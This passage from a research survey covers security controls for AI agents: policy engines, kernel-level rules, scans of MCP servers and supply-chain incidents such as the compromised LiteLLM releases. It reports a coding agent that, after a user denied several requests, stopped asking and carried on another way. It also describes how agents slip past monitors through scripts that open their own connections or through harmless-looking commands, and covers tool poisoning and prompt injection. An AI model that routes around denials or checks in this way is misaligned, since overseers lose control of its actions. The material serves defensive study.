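Rules can also change centrally while the system is running. The team added new rules this way in 30 further cases, and 27 turned out as intended without any change to the agents. The adapter contract of Microsoft's toolkit instead fixes the policy when a session starts, so that a mid-session change can't cause inconsistent behaviour. An administrator who discovers a leak would prefer to be able to change the rules during a session.

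Chen and colleagues say the main limit is that the checkpoint covers only actions that pass through a channel with their software attached. If an agent writes a script that opens its own connection to a mail service, no AgentEvent is created and nothing reaches the checkpoint.

### ActPlane and rules in the operating system

ActPlane is designed to handle that script. It uses eBPF, a Linux kernel feature that runs small, checked programs when a process opens a file, starts another program or connects to a network. Whatever framework the agent uses, its actions on the local machine eventually pass through these operations.

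Zheng and colleagues give the rules a simple language. Each names a source, a forbidden or required operation, and a reason. In simplified form, a rule for confidential files might be:

```text
source CONFIDENTIAL = file "/finance/**"

rule no-upload:
  block connect "*" if CONFIDENTIAL
  because "This process has read a confidential file."
```

When a process reads a file in the finance folder, the kernel attaches the label to that process. If the process writes a summary to a new file, that file gets the label too. A script that later reads the summary also gets the label, and the kernel blocks the script if it tries to open a network connection. This works even if no tool call in the chain mentions the finance folder, e-mail or the network. A rule can also stop a process or just send the agent a reminder.

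The agent cannot change the rules that an administrator loads before it starts. During the run, it can add restrictions for itself and its sub-agents, but it cannot loosen the ones it inherited. ACS, by comparison, runs with the host, and the administrator needs another way to keep a coding agent from editing the manifest or the adapter.

To test how much the lower position helps, Zheng and colleagues took 38 rules from real projects and prepared five recorded runs for each, two that complied and three that broke the rule. Some violations were direct tool calls, and others happened inside a script or behind a harmless-looking command. ActPlane detected 77.2% of the violations. Three systems that check tool calls detected 34% to 40%, and almost none of the violations hidden behind a harmless-looking command. Most of ActPlane's misses came from a language model's faulty translations of the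 written rules. Revising those translations once raised detection to 94.7%. With 32 rules active, ActPlane slowed a replay of typical agent work by 1.9%.

### The 361 safety tasks

The larger safety test used OpenHands, an open-source agent framework, and 361 workplace tasks from the OpenAgentSafety benchmark. Without ActPlane, the agent did something unsafe in 106 of the tasks. ActPlane stopped the unsafe action in 78 of those 106, or 74%.

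The 28 failures show what the operating system cannot interpret. In some, the harm was in the words of a message or the content of a file the agent was allowed to write. In others, it happened inside a separate service, such as a change to a database, where ActPlane had no hook. ActPlane also intervened in 16% of the tasks that had been safe without it (about 40 of 255). A typical cause was a harmless operation close to a forbidden one.

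The 74% is hard to apply to the e-mail rule for two reasons. First, each task asked for something that required an unsafe act, and a language model read the request before writing a policy for that task. A prompt injection that arrives later in an e-mail would not have been in the request. Second, because each task had its own policy, the experiment tested whether the engine can enforce suitable rules once someone has written them, not whether one rule works across many situations. The engine mostly can, when the harm is an operation on files, programs or the network.

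### Coverage and meaning

ActPlane covers more routes than the other two systems but has less information about each action. When a script sends an e-mail, ActPlane still detects the connection, while ACS may not. But ActPlane can only allow or block all mail through the company's server. ACS has the recipient in a named field, so it can apply the plain e-mail rule.

OpenAgentFlow falls between them. It has access to each e-mail's recipient and the history of several agents, so it can apply both e-mail rules, but only on the channels its owner has connected.

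The depth of the check also affects what the agent does next, because a bare refusal from the operating system gives the agent little information. ActPlane therefore sends back the reason written in the rule. In the test with 38 rules, the agent went on to comply after 97.7% of detections when it received the reason and after 31.4% when it did not. But the full system wrongly interfered in 18 of the 76 compliant runs, compared with one for the version without explanations.

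Even for operations, ActPlane covers only the Linux machine it is installed on. If the mail tool runs on a remote MCP server or on the model provider's computers, a gateway or the provider has to do the checking.

### What a new framework costs

Suppose the company with all three systems adopts another agent framework. The work it faces differs a good deal:

| | ACS | OpenAgentFlow | ActPlane |
|---|---|---|---|
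| Text of the rule | Moves unchanged if tools use the same field names | Moves unchanged if the new actions fit the common record | Moves unchanged on Linux if files and programs have the same names |
| Enforcement | An adapter must call the engine, supply the history and obey the verdict | Every new channel needs an interception hook and an event builder | The agent must start under the engine's control |
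| Effect tested so far | Identical verdicts for identical input | 97.62% accuracy on 1,220 recorded cases; 82.50% of attacks blocked on Android | Unsafe action stopped in 74% of 106 tasks |
| Remaining work | Test each interception point and each tool's fields | Test the records and look for unconnected routes | Pass explanations to the model and test for needless blocks |

ActPlane needs the least new code, but it still depends partly on the framework. It writes its explanations to a file, and a hook in the framework has to pass them to the model. Without that hook, the kernel can still block a forbidden operation, but the agent is more likely to struggle or give up. Zheng and colleagues ran the engine with both Codex and OpenHands, which is good evidence that the enforcement itself is portable.

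ACS requires the most from each framework, since an adapter may have to serve eight interception points and keep track of labels. Microsoft has often already written the adapter, which leaves the customer to test it and keep up with changes such as the toolkit's version 4.0.0, which merged 45 Python packages into five. With OpenAgentFlow, a new framework that acts only through connected channels might need almost nothing, while one that controls a desktop in a new way would need a new hook and event builder.

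These systems are enough to reject the strong claim that fragmentation blocks portable controls. Both the text of a rule and its enforcement can move. ActPlane moves enforcement between frameworks, and OpenAgentFlow moves it between channels. There is much less evidence about the controls' effects, because none of these studies tested the same model with and without the same rule in several frameworks. The figures of 97.62% and 74% cannot be used to rank the systems, because they come from different tasks, rules and definitions of success.

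A company could use ACS and ActPlane together to enforce the e-mail rule. ACS would check the recipient of every ordinary tool call, and ActPlane would stop scripts from connecting directly to any mail service. The mail tool would then need to run as a separate process with its own permission to connect. Alice would still get her summary, provided the adapter puts her address in the right field.

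## Studies of deployed servers, products and users

A control that relies on the Model Context Protocol (MCP) helps only where companies use the protocol and, judging by downloads, they use it heavily. In July 2026 the MCP project reported close to half a billion downloads a month across its four main software kits. Anthropic put the figure at more than 400 million, up fourfold that year.

Download counts are an unreliable measure of deployments. Each download of a kit usually adds one to the count, and automated test systems often download it again on every run. A team that tests its mail server 100 times a day could add 3,000 downloads a month with a single server. Download counts can also understate deployments, because a company can download a kit once and copy it to thousands of machines.

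*Ads for Agents* (2026), a study of advertising in tool results, counted 332,130 remote endpoints and more than 150,000 packages that run only on the user's own computer in its November 2026 census. There are roughly 1,000 monthly downloads for every server or package counted. Some of these downloads must come from clients and private servers, which the census could not count, and many others must be repeat downloads.

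### What scans of public servers find

Several smaller studies examined the security of public servers, which they found through different sources. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used two search engines that index internet-connected machines, then contacted each candidate to confirm that it was a live MCP server. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) combined eleven sources, including server directories and public records of web certificates, and tested live servers in July 2026. *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (Sohail, 2026) took servers from two directories.

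Other researchers read servers' source code instead of contacting the servers. In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) scanned the code behind entries in the official MCP registry as it stood in August 2026. *My Credentials, Please* (2026) examined open-source, locally run servers from a catalogue of 21,097.

| Study | Servers examined | Authentication | Weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | 7,973 live servers | 59% required it, 41% did not | At least one flaw in each of 119 servers tested in depth |
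| Padilla | 640 confirmed, 414 tested | 8% of those tested used OAuth | 68 reportable vulnerabilities |
| Sohail | 76 reachable, of 179 tried | 83% required it, 9% did not | None found in the 7 open servers |
| Kraishan | Code of 14,353, of 21,643 registered | Code of about 7% left the server exposed | About 7.6% with a high-severity weakness |
| *My Credentials, Please* | Code of 4,292 | Not applicable to local servers | 66% flagged for potential vulnerabilities |

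Without authentication, a mail server cannot distinguish an employer's agent from a stranger's, though authentication would not enforce the e-mail rule. The share of open servers varies so much partly because the researchers looked in different places. Search engines pick up anything exposed to the internet, including experiments, while a directory mostly lists servers that their makers want people to use. Zhou and colleagues examined a random sample of open servers more closely and found that most were tests or demonstrations, but one was an internal customer database that let anyone query more than 5,000 records.

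The same method may also miss servers that require authentication. Zhou and colleagues included a server only if it returned a valid reply to MCP's opening handshake, but Sohail found that such servers often reject connections before completing the handshake. The true share of open servers could therefore be lower than 41%.

Padilla reports that 91.8% of the tested servers lacked OAuth, but some of those servers used a fixed token or key instead. In the one scan where Padilla counted servers that offered tools without requiring any credential, 106 of 464 (23%) did so.

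Authentication has probably become more common since 2025, when Goldberg, of the security company Knostic, reported 1,862 exposed servers. All 119 that Knostic checked by hand listed their tools without requiring authentication. But Knostic's search used a different method, so the difference in results is not a measured trend.

Sohail's results suggest that whether a server requires authentication depends more on the hosting company than on the individual developer. Smithery puts a common login service in front of its customers' servers, and 53 of the 56 it hosted required authentication, compared with 10 of the 20 hosted elsewhere. One shared service can protect many servers whose developers might not have added a login themselves, although developers who care about security may also be more likely to choose such a host. Relying on shared services also has a disadvantage, because Cloudflare's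 network carried 65 of the 76 servers and a failure there could cut agents off from most of them. The sample is small and its date is doubtful, since Sohail gives June 2025 but the official registry's earliest records are from that September.

### Why the counts of weaknesses disagree

*Model Context Protocol (MCP) at First Glance*, a 2025 study by Hasan and colleagues, provides the historical baseline. According to Kraishan, it found general vulnerabilities in 7.2% of 1,899 open-source servers. Kraishan's own estimate is 7.6%, but the similarity does not show that security stayed the same, because the two studies used different detectors on different servers and Kraishan's figure covers only severe weaknesses.

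Automatic scanners also raise many false alarms. Kraishan checked 294 of the scanner's findings by hand and judged 56% to be real, ranging from 17% for one kind of weakness to 93% for another. Correcting for false alarms lowered the share of servers with a high-severity weakness from 11.1% to 7.6%. The 66% in *My Credentials, Please* is the share of servers that static analysis flagged for potential vulnerabilities, not the share that an attacker could exploit.

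Most of the severe weaknesses in Kraishan's census were ordinary configuration mistakes, such as turning authentication off or accepting connections from anywhere. Kraishan's scanner found no overt tool poisoning, in which a tool's description contains hidden instructions to the model, but it could have missed disguised instructions. Padilla reported tool poisoning on 47 of 414 servers, but that category also includes tool lists that change during a session. Still, the results give some support to the old argument that a standard configuration written by experts would prevent many of the most common errors.

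Code scans cannot examine servers whose code is not public. *No-Box Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) found that 3,007 of 18,770 servers in the official registry (16.0%) offered a remote endpoint but no public code or package. Published code may also differ from what the operator runs.

Gaps in shared software have reached deployed servers, though checks on individual servers could make up for some of them. *MCPGuard* (2026) tested 32 public servers from companies such as Adobe, Google and Microsoft for gaps it had found in MCP's TypeScript kit. All 32 accepted two kinds of malformed information that they should have rejected. For a third kind, 15 of the 21 servers that offered the relevant feature explicitly rejected the request.

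### Servers that change or disappear

A server may change after an administrator approves it. Kraishan found that 51% of the 8,900 registered servers with more than one version had changed their description, packages or endpoints. In 370 cases, the endpoint moved to a different host while the registered name stayed the same. Most of these moves were probably routine, but neither the registry nor an installed client can distinguish a routine move from a takeover.

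The registry does not record tool definitions. If the maker of a mail server renames the field that holds the recipient, an e-mail policy that relies on the old name may fail, and the registry would show no change. A gateway can store the approved definitions and raise an alert when the server's current definitions differ from them.

Public servers also often disappear quickly. Of the 464 that Padilla confirmed on 21 July, 193 (41.6%) were gone three days later. The servers with the most serious problems disappeared less often, with 9 of 41 (22%) gone.

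### Whether older servers have followed the authentication rules

MCP has revised its authentication rules four times since its launch. Dhamsania (2026) argues in a November VentureBeat article, *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*, that any server from MCP's first year "likely carries assumptions the spec has already moved past". This is plausible, but the article contains no measurements.

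The closest evidence comes from Kraishan's census. Among servers that still declared a deprecated form of HTTP connection, 44.2% had a high-severity finding, compared with 12.3% of those that used the current form. But the deprecated form is only a rough sign of age, both percentages include false alarms, and the findings cover more than authentication.

Zhou and colleagues found that 1,118 (46%) of the 2,428 servers with OAuth in their study advertised Dynamic Client Registration, which the July 2026 revision deprecated. Using this method does not break the rules yet, but those servers may eventually have to replace it. None of these studies followed the same servers from one revision to the next, so how many have updated is unknown.

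The detailed tests by Zhou and colleagues cannot settle this either. The researchers found 325 flaws in 119 servers, but they chose those servers because outsiders could register and complete the login. They had to leave out 316 servers with strict company access controls, and those servers may well have been more secure.

All the scans of live servers also miss companies' own mail servers, which matter most for the e-mail rule. These would normally run on a private network or an employee's computer, where a public scan cannot reach them. The exposed customer database appeared in the results only because its owner had made a mistake.

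### What the makers of agents disclose

The scans cover servers, but the product that connects to a server determines which checks an employer can add. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues documented 30 widely used agents as of 31 December 2025, using public information and correspondence with the makers. They did not test how the products behaved.

Twenty of the 30 supported MCP, including 12 of the 13 enterprise products, according to the AI Agent Index website. Far fewer makers published evidence about safety:

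| Public information | Products, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Support for MCP | 20 |
| A way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
| Detailed traces of actions, with visible reasoning | 10 |
| A sandbox or other isolation | 9 |
| A system card (safety report) on the agent itself | 4 |
| Testing by a third party | 3 |

Nine products had no documented guardrails, and 25 disclosed no results from internal safety tests. Twelve either offered no usage monitoring or only told users when they had reached a limit. Seven of the 13 enterprise products described guardrails that customers could set up, but no sandbox, which left much of the protection to the customer.

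MCP support is therefore weak evidence that an employer can oversee a product. It also does not guarantee that an MCP gateway would receive all of the product's tool calls. Staufer and colleagues note that makers often promote their own connectors over open MCP servers. If an agent sends e-mail through such a connector, a gateway that handles only MCP traffic will not receive the message.

A product may have safeguards that the index has no information about. A maker might describe its monitoring only to paying customers, and just 4 of the 30 gave substantive comments on their entries. Documented safeguards may also not work as described. The index excludes development frameworks and companies' internal agents, so it does not cover libraries such as LangChain or most of what employers build with them. Its cut-off was nearly a year ago, and some of these products will have changed a good deal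 since.

### How software practitioners decide on permissions

Many permission rules end in a question to the user, so their effect depends on the answer. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026. The interviewees used tools such as Claude Code, GitHub Copilot and Codex. The researchers then surveyed 115 other practitioners, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions.

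Respondents were most comfortable with limited, low-risk access. Almost all (98.1%) said they were more likely to allow an agent to read than to grant other permissions, and 76.6% checked requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully. Most would never give an agent sensitive data (61.7%) or access to e-mail or other personal information (58.9%). Two thirds (67.3%) were less likely to approve a request that did not fit the task.

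About 70% of respondents said they paid close attention to permissions, but only 47.7% said they read each request carefully. A third skimmed the requests, a fifth approved them by default, and a third said they had become less careful over time. Salerno and colleagues also cite a figure that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts. Many of those approvals may be sensible, but the high rate is little evidence that users consider each prompt.

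Practitioners understood agents mainly through what they could see, such as changed files, logs and displayed reasoning. Of the survey respondents, 73.0% claimed to understand their agent's behaviour fully, while almost half of the interviewees said they understood it only partly or not at all. More than half of the respondents wanted lasting audit logs, and a similar share wanted finer control over permissions.

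The participants reported their own behaviour and may have made it sound better than it was. The researchers did not observe them at work or examine their permission logs. Recruiting volunteers through professional contacts and social media may have attracted people with strong views about agents. Office workers who use an agent for e-mail might also answer differently from programmers.

### When the same label means different things

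Findings by Salerno and colleagues, who did not compare products, suggest why rules that look alike could mislead users. An employee might learn in one product that "ask first" means a prompt before every e-mail action. In a second product, a similarly named setting might let the agent create drafts without asking, as Michael and Roesner found with Claude's "Needs approval". An employee who judges the agent by what it visibly does would see no prompt, and might discover the difference only by finding the draft.

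Refusals can be ambiguous too. One interviewee rejected several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and continued another way. The interviewee could not tell whether the new approach complied with the refusals. "Deny" might mean that the agent must not run this command, or must not pursue this result by any means. If "deny" means different things in two products, an employer can copy a rule from one to the other and get different protection.

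Even when two products enforce a rule identically, the number of other approval prompts they show could affect how well it works. If one asks only about outside e-mail and the other also asks about every file it reads, employees using the second are more likely to approve an outside e-mail out of habit. Blocking all outside e-mail automatically avoids this problem. To compare products, an employer would have to give employees the same realistic tasks in each, include a request they ought to refuse, and count the messages that reach an outside test address.

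## Reported flaws in components that many agents share

The scans of public servers mostly found separate mistakes by separate operators, but in 2026 researchers and maintainers also reported the kind of flaw the monoculture argument is about, in software that many agents share. Even when such a flaw exposes many users, convergence may not have caused the harm, because separately written products can all contain the same mistake. Whether it did depends on what would have happened if those users had run different software.

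### A design choice in MCP's official kits

In April 2026, OX Security, a company that sells security software, reported a weakness in how MCP's official software kits start local servers. The host starts such a server by running a command from its configuration. If outsiders can influence that configuration, they may be able to choose what the computer runs. The company's report, *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers*, counts more than 150 million downloads of affected software and more than 7,000 publicly accessible servers, and estimates that up to 200,000 installations are vulnerable.

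OX repeatedly asked Anthropic to change the design. Anthropic declined and, as Tom's Hardware also reported, told the researchers that the behaviour was "expected". According to OX, Anthropic considers this way of starting servers a secure default and expects each application's developer to check what goes into the configuration.

OX then sent more than 30 reports to individual projects. Its published list of ten affected products shows three as patched, one as having a warning, and six only as reported. The three makers who patched their products did so without any change to MCP, which is consistent with Anthropic's position. But the other seven products were still unpatched when OX published, which shows the risk of relying on every developer to make the same repair.

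OX wanted the kits to run only approved commands, and claims this would have "instantly protected millions of downstream users". But each product would have been safer only after its maker installed the new kit. A list of approved commands may not be enough either, since OX found a way around the list that one of the ten products already had.

More variety among the kits would probably not have helped much. The Python, TypeScript, Java and Rust kits all start local servers the same way because they follow the same design. A company that wrote its own kit would also have to start local programs and decide who may choose the command. OX found the weakness in the kits, but it is closer to a flaw in a shared specification than to a shared coding error.

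### The same flaw in five unrelated servers

Stanciuc (2026), in *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw*, reports that Google, JPMorgan Chase, the database company Weaviate, the French government's digital directorate and the Indonesian city of Tangerang each had to fix a server-side request forgery flaw in MCP servers they had built separately. This kind of flaw lets an outsider use a server to reach addresses that should be off limits, such as a company's internal systems.

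Syed Anas Mohiuddin, an independent researcher, reported all five. In May, Mohiuddin had argued that the problem was structural and predicted that teams that shared no code or owner would all produce it. MCP servers often accept an address from an agent and send a request to it, and a developer can easily forget to check where the address leads.

Variety did not prevent the flaw here, and in one case may have introduced it. The flaw appeared only in JPMorgan's adaptation of an Amazon Web Services project, and according to Mohiuddin, the original never fetched addresses supplied by the caller.

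Each organisation also needed its own fix. Google's repair protected users of its MCP Toolbox for Databases, versions 0.3.0 to 1.4.0 of which had the flaw, but did not help the other four. In October, Mohiuddin still had open findings on five US federal servers, including one for veterans' claims. The severity of the Google flaw is unclear. Stanciuc rates it 8.0, or high, while sec-certs' *CVE-2026-14540* (2026), a database entry on the flaw, lists it as medium.

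MCP's contribution to this flaw is hard to establish. Request forgery is older than MCP and can affect any web service that fetches addresses for its users, including a tool built for function calling. MCP may have made the flaw more common by encouraging many teams to publish such tools. Testing this would require knowing how many servers Mohiuddin checked and how often the flaw occurs in similar tools built without MCP.

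### A permission check that depended on the protocol version

Google's toolbox also had a flaw directly relevant to portable permissions. An administrator can limit each tool to tokens with a particular scope. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-11719* (2026), the server enforced these limits for clients that used the November 2025 version of MCP but not for clients on three older versions it still supported.

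The rule's text was the same for every client, but its enforcement depended on the client's version of the standard. Other companies' database servers would not have had this bug, though their makers would also have had to write the check for every version they supported. Google could have avoided the problem by supporting fewer versions, but that would have cut off older clients. A standard with several versions in use therefore brings back some of the fragmentation it was meant to remove.

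### Two compromised releases of LiteLLM

The clearest case of harm from a shared implementation involves LiteLLM, an open-source gateway and Python library that gives applications one interface to many model providers. JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim* puts its lifetime downloads at more than 480 million. On 24 March 2026, attackers uploaded two credential-stealing versions to PyPI, the public registry for Python packages. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's AI incident database entry, *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026), puts the number exposed at more than 2,500 organisations and 434,000 software pipelines. It does not include how many of them lost credentials.

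Some of those affected may not have known they used LiteLLM. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) warns that agent frameworks and MCP servers could have installed the package automatically as a dependency. A company that ran two frameworks for variety could therefore have received the same malicious code through both.

An organisation that used a different gateway, and had no copy of LiteLLM inside its other software, would have avoided the compromise. But LiteLLM's maintainers believe the compromise began with Trivy, a security scanner they ran when building releases. The makers of a rival gateway might have used the same scanner, and choosing that gateway would then have offered less protection than it seemed to.

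The harm to LiteLLM's own users depended on how they had installed it. The official container image, a ready-made package of the gateway and all the software it depends on, specified exact versions of its components and was not affected. LiteLLM's hosted service and older copies that nobody updated that day were also unaffected.

The maintainers tightened their release process after March, but another malicious version, 1.107.0, came out on 21 October. LiteLLM reports that its own release system built, signed and published it, so the signature did not protect users. This time the official container images were also affected, so users who had chosen them because they were safe in March could still have installed the malicious version.

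The October incident did not affect enterprise customers on a private release, who received the same product through a separate channel. In both incidents, differences in versions and channels protected some users without requiring a second gateway.

Delaying updates is another way to create such differences, but it leaves known flaws unpatched for longer. SC Media, a security news site, reported that attackers exploited a different LiteLLM flaw within 36 hours of its disclosure. PyPI or the maintainers removed both malicious releases within about three hours, so a company that waited 24 hours before installing any release would have avoided them. It would also have had 12 hours to patch the exploited flaw, if the patch came out with the disclosure. Three cases are too few to justify a general rule, though, and if everyone waited, a malicious release might take longer to discover.

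### When the control itself is the shared service

Some organisations leave the gateway that their agents share open to outsiders. *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) describes a scan by the security company Wiz of roughly 3,000 LiteLLM gateways reachable from the internet. Nearly 300 of them (9.6%) accepted a default master key or required no authentication. Better defaults could prevent these configuration mistakes in new installations, but operators of existing ones may have to correct the settings themselves.

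Wiz also found two flaws in the code. One was in the check on MCP clients' credentials, and the researchers confirmed it on hundreds of public gateways. The other was in the feature that lets operators add their own safety checks, and it could give an attacker who had already logged in full control of the machine.

Shared logs can spread a leak. In March 2026, LiteLLM found that its records of safety checks could include API keys in plain text. The keys could also reach OpenTelemetry traces, where anyone with access to the organisation's monitoring system could read them. Connecting the gateway to the monitoring system could therefore expose the keys to more people, although OpenTelemetry did not cause the leak. Separate logs would have contained the leak better but made auditing harder.

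A gateway can also misapply a permission. For about three hours in February, LiteLLM gateways rejected a new Anthropic model even where administrators had allowed every Anthropic model. The gateway had updated its list of models but not the list it used to interpret the rule. Nothing leaked, but users were wrongly denied access. An organisation with separate checks in each framework would not have had this fault everywhere at once, but someone would have had to update every check when the new model appeared.

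Services outside the organisation carry similar risks. OX submitted a malicious test entry to 11 MCP registries, and nine accepted it. Having many registries offered little protection because most did not check new entries adequately.

Fadilpašić (2026), in *Experts say they were able to create a rogue agent*, reports that a single edit permission was enough to create a rogue agent on Google's platform for hosting agents, and that one compromised agent could take over every other agent in the same project. This resembles the trust attacks in Schneider's workshop report. Dividing the agents among separate projects should limit the damage.

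### How quickly repairs reached users

In the cases with known timings, the central repair of a shared component was often fast, but users still had work to do:

| Event | Central response | Work left for users |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious LiteLLM releases, 24 March | Removal after 40 minutes or three hours, depending on the source; clean release on 30 March | Find affected machines and replace exposed credentials |
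| Malicious LiteLLM release, 21 October | Frozen on PyPI after about 1 hour 45 minutes; container images removed after 2 hours 40 minutes | Find affected machines and replace exposed credentials |
| Critical flaw in LiteLLM's enterprise edition | Private fix from 6 October, public fix on 27 October | Obtain and install the fix |
| MCP revision, 28 July | Support in all four main kits within a day | Update each client and server |

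Sources disagree on the first removal time. LiteLLM says the packages were live for about 40 minutes, but NHS Digital, in an alert for Britain's health service, puts the quarantine at 13:38 UTC, three hours after the upload. The October times come from the maintainers' own account, *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026). The team learned of the release after about an hour and twenty minutes. Removing the container images then took longer than freezing the PyPI package because the team had to wake the people with access.

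Removing a package prevents new installations but does not recover stolen credentials. Work done centrally still helped with the clean-up in March. The maintainers checked older releases and published digital fingerprints of the clean ones, and a user contributed scripts to find builds that had installed the bad versions.

The enterprise edition took longer to repair. LiteLLM (2026) explains that anyone can now ask an AI model to find the flaw by comparing a patch with the old code, so a public patch can alert attackers before users have installed it. The company therefore gave the fix to its paying customers first. Setting up the private channel was easy, but the company struggled to make sure that every customer knew about the fix and had applied it, so it delayed the public release by a week. Maintainers of free software would find this even harder, because they often don't know who their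 users are.

The July revision of MCP shows how quickly a planned change can spread. Kale reports that Cloudflare's kit for building agents supported it from the first day, and that customers such as Sentry and Linear adopted it right away. But developers had time to prepare because the maintainers had published a release candidate beforehand, which they could not do with a security fix that has to stay secret.

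A patch may also fail to protect users until they change a setting. Debian's *CVE-2026-11624* describes an option that Google added to its database toolbox to let administrators restrict which hosts the server accepts. To avoid breaking existing installations, Google set the default to accept any host and had the server print a warning. Administrators who installed the update but ignored the warning were no safer than before.

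Maintainers who support several versions of one product have to fix each of them, much as the makers of separate products do, and they can miss one. On 3 September, LiteLLM's developers merged a fix for a fault that made the gateway use more and more memory, but they left it out of the stable version they tagged two days later. One customer's gateways crashed repeatedly between 7 and 9 September before LiteLLM issued a corrected version.

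### Why more reports need not mean more flaws

Counting such cases does not show whether shared components have more flaws than separate ones. Researchers have good reason to examine LiteLLM, because a flaw there can affect thousands of organisations. A gateway that one company wrote for its own use may have the same flaws, but outsiders may never examine it.

Suppose a popular gateway and ten little-used ones each have 10 serious flaws, and researchers find 80% of the flaws in the popular gateway but only 5% of those in the others. They would report 8 flaws in the popular gateway and 5 in the other ten combined. The popular gateway would look worse, even though it had only 2 undiscovered flaws and the others had an average of 9.5. A company that switched to a little-used gateway because of those reports would take on more unknown flaws, though fewer attackers might be looking for them.

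Openness also distorts the record. LiteLLM's website lists 17 posts under "incident-report", including some about ordinary outages and one about an attack that did not affect LiteLLM. A competitor that publishes nothing would appear to have a better record. To compare failure rates, researchers would have to examine popular and little-used components with the same methods and effort, and count the installations of each. AI may make this more practical, since Wiz used Claude Code to search LiteLLM's code for flaws. But attackers can use similar tools, so they may soon examine little-used gateways too.
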